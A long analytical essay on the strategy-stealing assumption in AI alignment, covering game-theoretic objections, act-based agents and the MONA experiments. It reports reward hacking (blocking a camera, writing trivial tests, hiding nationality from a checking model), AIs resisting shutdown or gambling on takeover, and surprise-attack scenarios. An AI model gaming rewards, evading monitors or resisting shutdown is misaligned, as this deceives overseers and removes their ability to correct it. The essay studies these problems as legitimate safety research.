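Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, tried to make the idea measurable, in principle, in a single AI. *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (Hubinger, 2020) begins with optimization power, which is roughly how much better a system does than chance.

Rank all the actions a system might take by how well they serve some goal *U*, and then choose one at random from the best fraction *q*. A system that chooses in this way is called a quantilizer. If *q\** is the fraction at which the quantilizer does as well as a model *M*, then the model's optimization power is

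opt*U*(*M*) = −log₂ *q\**.

A model that does as well as a random pick from the best eighth of actions has 3 bits of optimization power, and one that does as well as a random pick from the best 1/1,024 has 10. Hubinger suggests giving simple policies more weight than complicated ones when setting up the ranking.

Let train(*U*) be the model that a training procedure produces when developers aim it at goal *U*. Hubinger calls the procedure compatible with strategy-stealing if the standard deviation of opt*U*(train(*U*)) is small across all the goals people might want a model to pursue.

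Suppose a procedure reaches 20 bits when developers aim it at a company's profits, but only 8 when they aim it at leaving the world in a good state. The standard deviation is 6. A procedure that reached 12 bits for both would have a standard deviation of zero. It would be worse at making money but would still pass Hubinger's test, which measures whether an AI serves different goals equally well.

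He gives the example of an AI that does whatever Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, tells it to. Pichai wants Google to make money, but he presumably also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in a good state. If the AI is much better at making money, he may give it a great deal of power for that purpose without realising that his other values will lose out in the long run. Even if he did realise, competition from companies with similar systems might force him to do it.

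Hubinger's definition requires interchangeable goals rather than the interchangeable players in Taylor's theorem, so it applies even when there is no unaligned rival. He thinks it is more useful than the alternatives in a world with one dominant AI or many similar ones. It also exposes a difficulty for ARC's plan. Money is easy to measure but people's control over it is not, so training might produce an AI that is much better at getting money than at keeping people in control of it.

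The measure can make a complicated goal seem to take more optimization than a simple one, even if the AI pursues both equally well, because the AI's program may have to include a description of its goal. One commenter proposed correcting for the length of the description. Nobody has a practical way to rank all the actions open to a powerful AI, so the definition is more useful for saying what developers should want than for testing a real system.

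### The condition that shares add up to one

*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), written under Hubinger's guidance, argues that the game-theoretic concept of strategy-stealing almost never applies directly to the situations in which people mention it. Theorem 1 covers a very particular game, and Theorem 2 requires a coalition of a certain size that knows the other players' strategies. The essay recommends keeping the term as an aid to thinking about competition and dropping most of the game theory. It seems right about the theorem's limited reach, but the conditions are worth keeping because they are a good guide to where the assumption might break.

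Critics have since focused on the condition that the shares add up to one, because real competitors can destroy the prize while they fight over it. A small game shows why this matters. Anna gets 3 points if she wins, 2 if Ben wins and nothing if they both lose. Ben gets 3 points if he wins and nothing otherwise. Anna moves first. She can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives her a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both of them lose. If she passes, Ben has the same three options, except that the button gives him the 60% chance of winning. If they both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

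Ben will press the button if he gets the chance, because a 60% chance of 3 points is worth 1.8, and passing would give him only 1.5. Anna can work this out, so she knows that passing is worth 1.2 points to her, a 60% chance of the 2 points she gets if Ben wins. Pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so she surrenders. She has the same button as Ben, but he gains from being willing to risk ruin. She can't copy that willingness because she cares what happens if he wins.

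Defenders of the assumption answer that once people have almost completely solved alignment, competition over long-run resources would be close to unit-sum, with a few exceptions. They also say they use the assumption as a starting point and then ask how far a particular situation departs from it. This is reasonable, but it means that anyone relying on the assumption has to estimate the size of the departures.

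By 2025, people working on the question distinguished two kinds of departure from the strategy-stealing assumption. The first kind includes arms races, where every side would prefer to spend less on weapons, so all would benefit from an agreement if they could trust each other to keep it. In the second kind, one side falls behind because of its values, and its rivals have no reason to agree to give up their advantage.

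## The case that such an AI will fall behind

An AI that serves human values might fall behind even if it is clever enough to compete. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, separates the labour in a contest from the values that direct it and from whatever those values protect. When a parent hires a guard to watch over her children, the guard does the labour, her values direct it, and the children are what she values. Carlsmith expects human workers to be hopelessly uncompetitive once AI can do every job, but says human values need not be doomed if capable AI systems serve them. He worries that some values are a handicap in themselves, even after researchers have solved the technical problem of pointing an AI at a goal.

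Taylor's theorem rules out this kind of handicap by assuming that the players' shares add up to one and that the players are interchangeable. Sceptics reject both assumptions, because a fight can destroy part of the prize and some players mind the loss less than others.

### Eleven ways the assumption could fail

Christiano anticipated most of these difficulties. The table lists the eleven failures from his 2019 post, with his view of how much each mattered.

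| Possible failure | What goes wrong | How serious he thought it was |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI alignment | People can build smart AI but can't make it serve them | The most important |
| 2. Value drift over generations | Later generations want different things | Very important in the past, but not something he worries about much |
| 3. Other alignment problems | Companies or governments pursue goals of their own | A real problem, but less worrying than AI |
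| 4. Human fragility | A rival can threaten people, who must survive to say what they want | A big extra liability, though he thought extreme defences would work |
| 5. Persuasion as fragility | A rival changes what people want | Potentially a huge liability, because isolation is costly |
| 6. Asymmetric persuasion | Some values are easier to spread than others | More important than fragility, because it matters before powerful AI exists |
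| 7. Value-sensitive bargaining | A minority uses threats that the majority can't copy | No strong view, but it could be a big deal |
| 8. Recklessness | Some actors take risks that careful ones won't | Probably not a big deal |
| 9. Unity and coordination | Actors with simple goals cooperate more easily | Probably not a big problem |
| 10. Simulations | Civilisations like ours may exist inside simulations, with unclear effects on strategy | Strange, but no obvious threat to the assumption |
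| 11. Other preferences | People care about more than long-run influence | Mostly not a big deal, though he wasn't confident |

Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Christiano's post, sorted the failures by cause. In some, influence is easier to gather for one goal than for another. In others, people want things besides influence, so they give up some influence for protection, moral scruples and present enjoyment, which a rival does without. He grouped threats and recklessness as the cases in which the game isn't zero-sum. These two, along with the advantage of easy cooperation, matter most when the sides come into conflict.

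### Threats that only one side can make

In Christiano's example, 99% of the world's powerful agents hold one set of values, X, and 1% hold another, Y. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The X-agents could make the same threat, but few would believe them, because they would risk 99% of the world to gain another 1%, while the Y-agents risk 1% to gain another 49%.

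If the X-agents give in, they keep 50 points. If they refuse, they keep 99 when the Y-agents are bluffing and nothing when they aren't. Refusing is therefore better on average only if the chance of a bluff is above 50/99, or about 51%. So if a minority can persuade people that its threat is as likely as not to be real, giving in is the better choice.

A policy of ignoring threats, meant to ensure that nobody gains by making them, may fail against opponents who have other reasons to follow through. A thief who announced that he ignored threats of punishment would still go to prison, because the state wants to deter other thieves. An AI with many opponents might likewise carry out a limited threat against one of them to intimidate the rest.

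A more flexible policy is to refuse just often enough that an excessive demand gains less on average than a fair one. If the Y-agents' fair share is 1% and they demand 50%, the X-agents can give in slightly less than 2% of the time, so the demand gains less than 1% on average. This should deter an opponent who calculates expected gains and agrees about what is fair. But if the Y-agents sincerely believe that 1.1% is fair and will destroy everything if refused, the X-agents would refuse about 9% of the time under the same policy, risking ruin over a tenth of a percentage point.

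Intelligent agents might see all this and avoid the worst outcomes. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* accepts that smart agents will likely avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but argues that several common reasons for expecting this aren't compelling. Even if the agents do avoid catastrophe, they might still divide what they were competing for unfairly.

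Wei Dai's button game between Anna and Ben shows how this can happen. Anna surrenders at once because Ben's victory is worth 2 points to her. To see how much her choice depends on those 2 points, we can replace them with a variable, *v*. Ben will still press the button if he gets the chance, so Anna gets 1.8 points if she presses it herself, 0.6 × *v* if she passes, and *v* if she surrenders.

Anna surrenders whenever *v* is above 1.8. If she cared nothing for Ben's victory, she would press, winning 60% of the time and ruining both of them 40% of the time. If Ben also got 2 points from her victory, passing would be worth 2.5 to him, the average of 3 and 2, compared with 2 for surrendering and 1.8 for pressing. Anna would expect him to pass and would pass too, so each would win half the time. The button favours neither of them, and Ben comes out ahead because he alone regards his opponent's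 victory as no better than ruin.

This is also where the game departs from the theorem. In a two-player game whose shares always add up to one, any two outcomes that are equally good for Ben must be equally good for Anna. Here Ben gets nothing whether Anna wins or they both lose, so he is indifferent between the two, but Anna gets 3 points if she wins and none if they both lose. Rescaling the points therefore cannot make this a unit-sum game.

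Neither player in the original game takes a risk, and no other outcome would be better for both. So defenders of the assumption may be right that capable agents would bargain to avoid destruction, but the careful side could still lose everything it was bargaining for.

How much this matters depends on the rival. An AI that would kill everybody and make paperclips offers people almost nothing if it wins, so *v* is close to zero and they have no reason to surrender. A dictator with a powerful AI, who would leave most people alive and fairly comfortable, has a much stronger position against a careful opponent. An unaligned AI could gain the same advantage by promising to leave people the Earth and take the rest of the universe. If people believed the promise, an AI that put their safety first would be under heavy pressure to accept.

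So the objection still holds, at least for rivals who can do great damage and whose victory people could live with. The best reply is to prevent anyone from getting such a button, and that reply doesn't rely on strategy-stealing.

### Risks that careful people won't take

A reckless actor can gain an advantage without making threats. Suppose a shortcut would let a group with 1% of the world's resources double its share, at a 5% risk of destroying everything. An AI that cares only about its own share would take the shortcut, because doing so raises its expected share from 1% to 1.9%.

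Taylor's strategy for the majority is to have each of 99 human teams do what the AI does. If they all took the shortcut along with the AI, and the risks were independent, the chance that nobody destroyed the world would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. They couldn't all double their shares, either. In a unit-sum game, copying a bad bet doesn't put the majority behind its rival, but here it would almost certainly destroy the world.

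Finnveden noticed a related advantage of being small. Every group benefits when others take care to avoid extinction, but a group that expects only a small share of the future has little reason to spend its own resources on this. It can leave the precautions to larger groups and use those resources to grow.

Christiano doubted that recklessness would matter much, because it seems much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. Fewer people are trying, but he didn't think the difference in numbers was large enough to make accidents the greater danger. If most of the danger comes from deliberate attempts, being willing to risk accidents is less of an advantage. He added that this depends on the available technology and that he could easily be wrong even about the present.

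Wei Dai replied that the list had left out people who might deliberately try to end all life to end suffering, and who could build AI systems with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage, and that this might deserve separate treatment. His reply therefore lowers the estimate of one danger by pointing to a larger one. That is a reasonable way to rank problems, but it does little to support the claim that an AI protecting people can compete.

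An AI may also gamble without wanting anybody dead. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers an AI that expects its developers to shut it down and wants to keep existing. For it, a small chance of taking over is better than certain defeat. The essay cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model due for replacement within months might have to act as soon as it had any chance of success. People who control most of the world's resources can't copy this strategy, because they would be risking a great deal on poor odds.

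However, a desperate AI that acts at poor odds will usually fail, and its failed attempt shows people what to look for. A series of impatient models might leave people better prepared than a single patient one would.

### Rivals that cooperate more easily

Some goals are easy to write down. If one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, they can agree on a ratio and merge into a single organisation that makes both, which leaves them nothing to dispute. People who are gathering flexible influence can't do this, because they don't yet know what they will want. Until they do, they need a way to govern what they own together.

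Christiano credits Wei Dai with the objection that if unaligned AIs with 1% of resources form one very efficient coalition, the humans may be unable to form 99 others that work as well. The teams in Taylor's strategy must also grow with the opposing coalition. If ten unaligned AIs with 1% each merged, the humans would need nine teams with 10% each, each as well run as the merged AI.

Christiano thought people had adequate ways of managing this. Ten groups with 1% each could pool their resources and draw lots for control of the whole 10%. Each group's expected share would still be 1%, and they wouldn't have to agree about anything else. They could also postpone the draw, so that everyone had time to become wiser and strike bargains before knowing who would win. Or they could divide the proceeds, let members vote to block certain uses, or appoint someone they all trusted. He expected such arrangements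 to work best among people who had similar preferences and didn't fear one another.

Wei Dai was less confident. He thought coordination could be hard even in the long run, particularly over cosmic distances, and cited the economist Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard. A lottery also requires the losers to give up control of their future peacefully, which a country or a religion may be unwilling to do.

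The size of the advantage matters more than whether it exists. If unity lets the AI coalition's resources grow by 10% a year while the humans' grow by 8%, a coalition that starts with 1% of the total needs about 250 years to match the humans' resources. If AI speeds up the whole economy and the rates are 100% and 80%, it needs about 44 years. People might well notice and respond in that time. The objection is therefore weaker than the one about threats, but it gets stronger the longer people take to decide what they want.

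### Values that burn what they win

The cases above assume that a rival wants resources in order to do something with them. Carlsmith thinks the hardest opponents might instead be what he calls locusts, value systems focused only on growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maker that reaches a new galaxy wants to keep enough of it to make paperclips, while a locust would burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner.

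A small model shows what difference this makes. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by spending what they have. They divide the second galaxy in proportion to their spending. If Anna spends *a* and Ben spends *b*, Anna ends up with

(0.5 − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*),

which is what she has left of the first galaxy plus her share of the second. Setting the derivative with respect to *a* to zero gives *b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. Ben faces the same problem, so each spends 0.25 and ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy. Together they have burned half a galaxy for nothing, since they would have divided the second one equally if both had spent much less. They would each do better under a treaty.

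If Ben is instead a locust who cares only about the second galaxy, he spends his entire 0.5. Anna's best response is to spend about 0.21, which leaves her with 0.29 of the first galaxy and wins her 29% of the second, for a total of about 0.59. Ben takes the other 71% of the second galaxy. Anna could copy him and spend everything, but she would then win half of the second galaxy and keep none of the first, for a total of 0.5, which is worse by her own standards.

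Such an AI can't negotiate with locust-like rivals. Carlsmith compares offering a locust a treaty to cooperating with an opponent who always cheats, and he concludes that people would have to prevent or restrain such competitors.

Whether locusts would gain anything depends on the physics of space travel. Some defenders of strategy-stealing expect that a tiny fraction of a civilisation's resources could launch huge numbers of probes at close to the speed of light, so burning more would bring almost no benefit. Raising a probe from 99% to 99.9% of that speed takes about three and a half times the energy and shortens the journey by less than 1%. Sceptics answer that a locust could send more ships, including warships, instead of faster ones.

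They also disagree about whether a settled galaxy would be easy to defend. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at perhaps 80%, and inferred that doing nothing about locusts would lose around 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith, who is not an expert on the physics, was surprised by how confident people were about warfare between galaxies. The only evidence is theoretical, so any such probability is a guess, but even an optimistic 80% implies a large expected loss.

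*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) is more hopeful about where competition leads. It argues that human values aren't arbitrary, because they evolved through Malthusian competition, the struggle among growing populations for limited resources that also produced every other complex form of life. If harsh competition produced values that people recognise as good, it might do so again. Losing would then be less terrible, but this wouldn't help ARC's proposal much. The proposal is meant to give people the future they would choose after reflection, and a winner that happened to share some human traits would be a poor substitute.

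Another item on Carlsmith's list applies directly to an AI guided by later reflection. Agents that reflect less may have a competitive advantage, even if they make mistakes by their own standards. ARC answers that the AI can gather influence at full speed and reflect later. That works for money or computers, which people can put to almost any use, but less well for decisions that somebody has to make early and can't reverse, such as whether to join a race to launch probes before anyone knows how to restrain locusts.

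### Moves that only work once

Some strategies work only for the side that uses them first. Suppose a small unaligned group, which could be an AI or people using one, could eliminate everybody else in a single attack that nobody could block. The human majority, with 99% of the world's resources, could destroy the group just as thoroughly, but only if it knew that the group existed. The group's obvious plan is therefore to hide until it is ready to attack.

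The majority is also less able to use the same kind of weapon, because it has billions of people living wherever the fighting takes place, while the attackers may have nobody they want to protect. On this view, the 99% starting share in Christiano's example is reassuring only if attack is difficult or secrecy fails. One sceptic thought that with present technology even 0.25% of the world's resources would give an attacker a high chance of victory. He gave no calculation for that figure, but his argument doesn't depend on it being so low.

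Defenders reply that strategy-stealing means that if one player has a good strategy, the other has one at least as good, not that copying is a good idea. In Hex, for example, Red must have a winning strategy, even though the proof doesn't show what it is. This is a fair correction, and it answers the objection that people would be foolish to imitate a surprise attack.

Even with this correction, the conclusion doesn't hold. If 100 equal groups, 99 of them human and one an AI, were all ready and equally willing to strike, then by symmetry there would be a 99% chance that a human group wins. In that sense an equally good strategy does exist. But the winning group would have to wipe out the other 98 human groups along with the AI. Under the theorem, this is a human victory, but hardly anybody guided by what people would conclude on reflection would agree. The players aren't interchangeable,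 because the human groups are unwilling to do to each other what the AI is willing to do to all of them.

A second reply is that Christiano had already covered these points under human fragility, recklessness and other preferences. He had discussed the parts of this argument, but mostly as ways for a rival to gain some extra influence. A successful first strike leaves the majority with nothing, so it changes the expected result far more than a modest handicap would.

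The best reply is Christiano's point that a large majority can stop a minority from doing harm. People already deal with most crime this way. Police don't need to be as good at burglary as burglars if they can find the burglars and greatly outnumber them.

This kind of prevention fails if even one attacker succeeds. A defence with a 98% chance of holding in any given year has about a 36% chance of holding for fifty years. People would need to find hidden groups before those groups were ready, so they would have to watch anyone who could build a dangerous AI for as long as it took to reach their verdict. Prevention could become much easier if technology came to favour defence, or if only a few organisations could build such systems.

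## The case for nearer judgments or less competition

An AI could avoid some of these handicaps by choosing each action according to what its user would want it to do next, rather than serving a verdict that people will reach only in the distant future. Alternatively, governments and companies could limit the competition so that people could take their time without falling behind.

### An AI that chooses one action at a time

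Christiano uses the term act-based agent for an AI that picks each action according to the user's near-term preferences about that action and has no long-run goal of its own. He has described three designs.

- An approval-directed agent takes the action the user would most approve of.
- An imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take.
- A narrow value learner works out the small goals behind what the user is doing and helps with those. It might learn that she wants an appointment on Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anybody.

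Such an AI can misunderstand people badly without doing great harm. Even with a crude picture of its user, it can tell that she wouldn't approve of being killed, and most pictures that are roughly right will lead it to ask her what to do and not to manipulate her. She can then correct its remaining errors. But the AI has only as much foresight as she does, and it doesn't take an action if she can't see how it helps her. Christiano therefore hoped that people would become more capable alongside their AI systems, so that users and machines stayed roughly equal.

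Wei Dai asked how an AI that follows short-term preferences could match a rival's long-term plans. Christiano replied that the preferences he meant were closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to starting a car company because car companies are profitable. Acquiring influence counts as a short-term preference because it concerns what the user will own and control soon, even if she decides much later how to use it.

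Wei Dai objected that Christiano's earlier designs dealt with much narrower wishes than this. He suspected that Christiano was using a vague term to mean narrow preferences when arguing that the AI was safe and broad ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano replied that the three designs were never meant to compete by themselves, but were candidates for one step of a larger training scheme, iterated distillation and amplification. In this scheme, a person works with a team of AI assistants, developers train a new AI to do what the whole team can do, and copies of the new AI become the assistants in the next round. The AI that people finally deploy learns from something smarter than its user, so its sense of which resources matter can reflect everything an unaligned AI knows.

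### Six meanings of "short"

Issa Rice, another commenter who found this exchange confusing, listed six ways a preference can be short or long. The table gives Rice's list with Christiano's answers.

| What varies | Short | Long | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The preference is about the near future | It is about the distant future | Short |
| What the AI evaluates | The next action | The whole future, measured against a goal | Short |
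| Reflection | What the user says now | What she would think after reflecting at length | Long |
| Search | The AI misses interesting consequences | It finds them | A separate matter of how good the AI is at optimizing |
| How the AI holds its aim | It aims at whatever the user wants, under that description | It aims at the particular things she happens to want | A separate matter, and either could fit |
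| Explanation | The user can understand the reasons for an action by herself | She can evaluate the reasons with AI help | Neither |

Christiano's AI therefore judges its next action by what the user would think of it after long reflection. In chess, a player's long-term preference is to win. Her short-term preference is the move that looks best at a glance, and her short-term preference-on-reflection is the move she would pick after studying the position for as long as she liked.

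Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, saw a problem with the first row. People like sweets and hold back only because of the later effects, so an AI that ignored those effects might conclude that its user wants to live on sweets. Christiano answered that he meant preferences about what happens soon, ranked by all the consequences, however distant. This avoids that mistake, but it means that a "short" preference already includes a judgment about the distant future.

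### Whether the AI should respect its user's mistakes

Wei Dai thought there was a fundamental tension between following a user's short-term preferences and succeeding in the long run. People make many mistakes that an ideal strategist with the same goals would avoid, such as failing to understand a subtle plan. An AI that defers to those mistakes will do much worse than one that understands the user's goals and plans for them with superhuman skill, especially when rivals are ready to exploit the user's errors. He compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman machine. She may know that her opponent is taking the better squares, but this doesn't help her unless she hands every move to a machine of her own that plays to win.

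Christiano's answer depends on the third row of the table. The AI follows preferences-on-reflection, so it has no reason to act on a mistake that the user would recognise after thinking well. If, on reflection, she would expect the resources other agents are gathering to be more useful than her own, she would prefer the AI to gather the same kinds of resources.

This deals with the competitive problem, but it makes the AI's behaviour depend on its estimate of what its user would think. Wei Dai noticed that an AI might resist being switched off if it expected its user, on reflection, to want it running. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had used the word "corrigible" for an AI that cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. Christiano accepted that an act-based agent is corrigible only if people would want it to be on reflection, and he suggested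 that developers might want to enforce corrigibility anyway, as a safeguard. Wei Dai added that the AI would have to learn how its user reflects and model the right person, and he wasn't sure that anybody had argued that it would do either. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and that if the plan fails, it will probably be because the AI isn't.

The appeal to reflection brings the act-based agent very close to the design it was supposed to replace. Its standard is nearly the same as *U′(a)*, the score a person would give an action after ideal reflection, which Christiano had already offered as a version of indirect normativity. He said that if an AI could estimate preferences-on-reflection perfectly, the difference between short and long preferences wouldn't matter much.

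The choice between near and distant judgments matters when the AI's estimate of them is wrong. An AI that misjudges what its user would want done today will probably still gather resources and ask her later. An AI that misjudges what she ultimately values, and then optimizes for its mistaken estimate, may efficiently build a world she doesn't want. This is a good reason to prefer judging actions, but ARC's AI already gets much of the benefit because it also keeps people safe and lets them decide later. An agent that used no distant verdicts would have to follow the preferences people express now, and Wei Dai's objection applies fully to that agent.

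### What an AI loses by looking one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind provide some experimental evidence on an AI trained to optimize only one step ahead. In *MONA*, they tested a method they call myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and they cite Christiano's approval-directed agents as having a similar aim.

Their method changes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward for what it does. Reward hacking is earning a high reward in a way that the designers would reject if they understood it. The group worries most about hacks that need several steps, because the early steps may look harmless or may interfere with how people evaluate the later ones. Ordinary training encourages these hacks by giving each action credit for the rewards that come after it. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

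- Ordinary training: the best action has the highest (reward now + expected later rewards).
- MONA: the best action has the highest (reward now + overseer's approval).

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. The AI can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

The simplest test was a grid game called Camera Dropbox. An agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. If the honest solution takes 5 moves, it scores 0.95. If the agent first pushes something in front of the camera, it can put both boxes in the hole, which scores 1.80 even if it takes 20 moves. Ordinary training finds the second plan. Under MONA, blocking the camera earns no immediate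 reward and doesn't help an honest player to finish, so the agent has no reason to do it.

In another experiment a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The first reward was for correct tests, thorough or not. Under ordinary training the model learned to write very easy tests and then poor programs that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests.

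The third test used invented loan applications. The model had to write a summary that left out the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the summary alone. The data were biased so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. In one pair of summaries, it described identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A second model that checked the summaries for mentions of nationality almost never flagged them. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on the form barely changed its results.

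*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the figures, which come from a check of the data that the DeepMind group released for a neural-network version of the grid game, not from a new experiment.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did what the designers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Each environment had a faulty reward, so an agent that chased the reward less effectively did the real task better. This makes short-sighted training seem to lose almost no performance, and the results don't measure how much it loses when the reward is accurate. Farquhar and colleagues expect some loss, and their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later thought it brilliant. An agent that needed human approval for each move would probably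 not have learned it.

The paper's theorems help to explain why MONA can perform worse than ordinary training. If the approval comes from a perfect judge of the future, MONA finds the best possible strategy. If it reflects how well some expert would do by taking over after the action, the AI does at least as well as that expert. Suppose the expert is choosing the first step in starting a business. Her usual first step would earn her 100. She would never have thought of a second option, but she can tell when she sees it that it would earn her 120. A third would earn 200, but only if it were followed by five more steps that she would never take, so she values it at 90. MONA chooses the second option, which beats imitating her, and misses the third. Ordinary training could find the third, but it would choose it just as readily if the 200 came from an accounting trick.

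It is unclear how large the loss would be in practice. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, argued that people can recognise good ideas that they couldn't have had. He often reads a student's research proposal and thinks that somebody should do it, although he wouldn't have come up with it himself. He expected agents trained this way to become much better at research than he is, though he didn't claim that they would match the best that ordinary training could do. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought that even Move 37 might have won approval from a top player, because Lee Sedol took it seriously as soon as he saw it. Other moves discovered by machines make sense to people only after they look about ten moves further ahead. Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgments of a good amateur to see how far it could surpass the amateur, which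 would measure the loss much more directly than existing tests.

For an AI competing with unaligned rivals, the disadvantage would probably matter more than it did in these experiments. Competing for money and computing power is more like Go than the loan task, because both resources are easy to count and surprising strategies are likely to work.

An overseer can get more foresight by consulting a team of experts or a prediction market, but this can also lead the overseer to approve hacks. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the job. The agent went back to hinting at nationality, because the hints improved the result. Filan explained that an overseer will approve a hack after foreseeing the good result but not how it comes about. An overseer who foresees neither, or both, won't reward it. Lindner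 agreed, and said the group had no general answer. ARC's distant verdict also scores actions by predicted results, so it faces the same danger, and it relies on honest answers and on judges from other futures to avoid it.

Heath, an independent researcher, has begun to study cases where the overseer is itself a trained model. In the best run, the agent never hacked its reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the low figure may be due more to too little training than to a flaw in learned approval. The absence of hacking isn't very reassuring either, since an agent that rarely finishes anything will rarely hack its reward.

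Farquhar and colleagues think closer monitoring is enough for today's systems, and propose MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. A developer who adopted it then would accept a handicap that competitors might refuse, unless they had all agreed to it.

### Separating reflection from the race

In 2021 Christiano argued for decoupling deliberation from competition. By deliberation he meant working out what we want, learning about the world and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. He feared that AI would speed up competition so much that it would shape what people end up wanting.

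Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals. They could stop competing until each has decided what they want, but Christiano thought this would be hard, because they would have to halt all fighting and any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. As a stopgap, he suggested they keep competing through AI systems, which would make money, fight wars and keep them safe. Meanwhile, Alice and Bob would deliberate, then tell the systems how to use what they had won.

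The stopgap is ARC's proposal seen from the user's side. It does not reduce competition, so it works only if the aligned systems can keep pace. If the strategy-stealing assumption is badly wrong, only a pause or a partial limit would help.

A limit could help even if it left the rival with the same relative advantage. In the earlier example of the AI coalition, cutting everyone's growth to a tenth gave people about 250 years instead of 44 before the coalition caught up. Human reflection doesn't speed up just because the economy does, so slower growth gives people more time to think before they lose their lead.

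States and companies would have to give up a great deal to reduce competition. A general slowdown would reduce the value of AI and of some military capabilities, which would change the balance of power. Whoever was ahead would therefore have the most to lose by signing an agreement. Christiano expected conflict between people who wanted to pause and people who wanted to decouple. Companies would have to forgo their most profitable systems, or at least train them in ways that reduce their performance, and each would need a way to check that the others were doing the same.

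Timing makes agreement harder. Before anyone knows who will win, Alice and Bob would both gladly promise to treat each other with respect. If competition moves quickly and their talks move slowly, one of them may become far more powerful before they agree on anything, and would then no longer need the promise. Christiano suggested they might first make a minimal agreement, for example that neither will look at the results of the competition until they have settled the rest. He admitted that such ideas were pretty weird.

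Even a successful agreement wouldn't protect people from one another's persuasion. Alice and Bob need to talk to learn, and each can use the conversation to manipulate the other. Christiano didn't expect anyone to separate learning from manipulation completely.

Christiano also thought that competition does some good. It weeds out communities that reason badly and people too careless to look after what they own, and he found the idea of losing this check scary. Wei Dai was more worried, because he suspected that societies had learned to reason well largely under pressure from rivals. He guessed that bad deliberation would lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to failures that are harder to avoid. Neither had much to base a number on, but if Wei Dai is closer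 to the truth, a long pause could be wasted.

Christiano imagined ten years or more of reflection, perhaps as long as a generation. When a commenter pressed him, he conceded that this might not be realistic. His best guess was that people would first quickly reach agreements that kept anyone from losing much by being slow, and that many would then take years or decades to decide what to do with their share. He didn't think even this was especially likely.

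By ARC's argument, an aligned AI has to look far ahead only when rivals seek long-run power, so a narrower agreement might be enough. States could allow other kinds of competition if they kept anyone from deploying an AI that seeks such power for itself. Ordinary companies could still compete using systems that look one step ahead. Inspectors would still have to tell an AI that gathers resources for its owners from one that gathers them for itself, and until somebody solves narrow elicitation, they can't find out just by asking the AI.

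## Does the best plan now depend on what people will finally want?

If nobody limits the competition, an aligned AI has to start gathering influence immediately for people who may take decades to decide what they want. ARC's argument works only if the best early moves are nearly the same whatever they decide. If people who will want to settle other planets and people who will want them left alone should acquire the same things this year, the AI loses nothing by not knowing which group it serves, but if they should acquire different things, a rival that already knows its goal has an advantage.

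### Common means to different ends

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals call for many of the same means. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom are its best-known advocates. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi would both do better if they survived, kept their goals, thought more clearly and had more resources. People usually cite the idea to argue that an AI with almost any goal might try to take power from humans. ARC instead cites it to explain why an aligned AI could use a rival's rules of thumb. The idea also supports Christiano's claim that resource gathering can be copied.

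David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the idea combines two claims, that certain things would help an agent reach its goals, for a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, J. Dmitri Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

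ARC mostly needs the claim about usefulness. Its AI has to know that influence would help people whatever they decide, but it doesn't have to predict what a stranger would do. Gallow's example still matters because something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the informal idea into a theorem. They use a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between a fixed number of states and earns a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about the future, so that a reward *t* steps away counts γ^*t* times as much as one now. For a reward function *R*, let *V\*R*(*s*, γ) be the most that an agent can earn in total if it starts in state *s*. Then

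POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over many reward functions *R*, of [*V\*R*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

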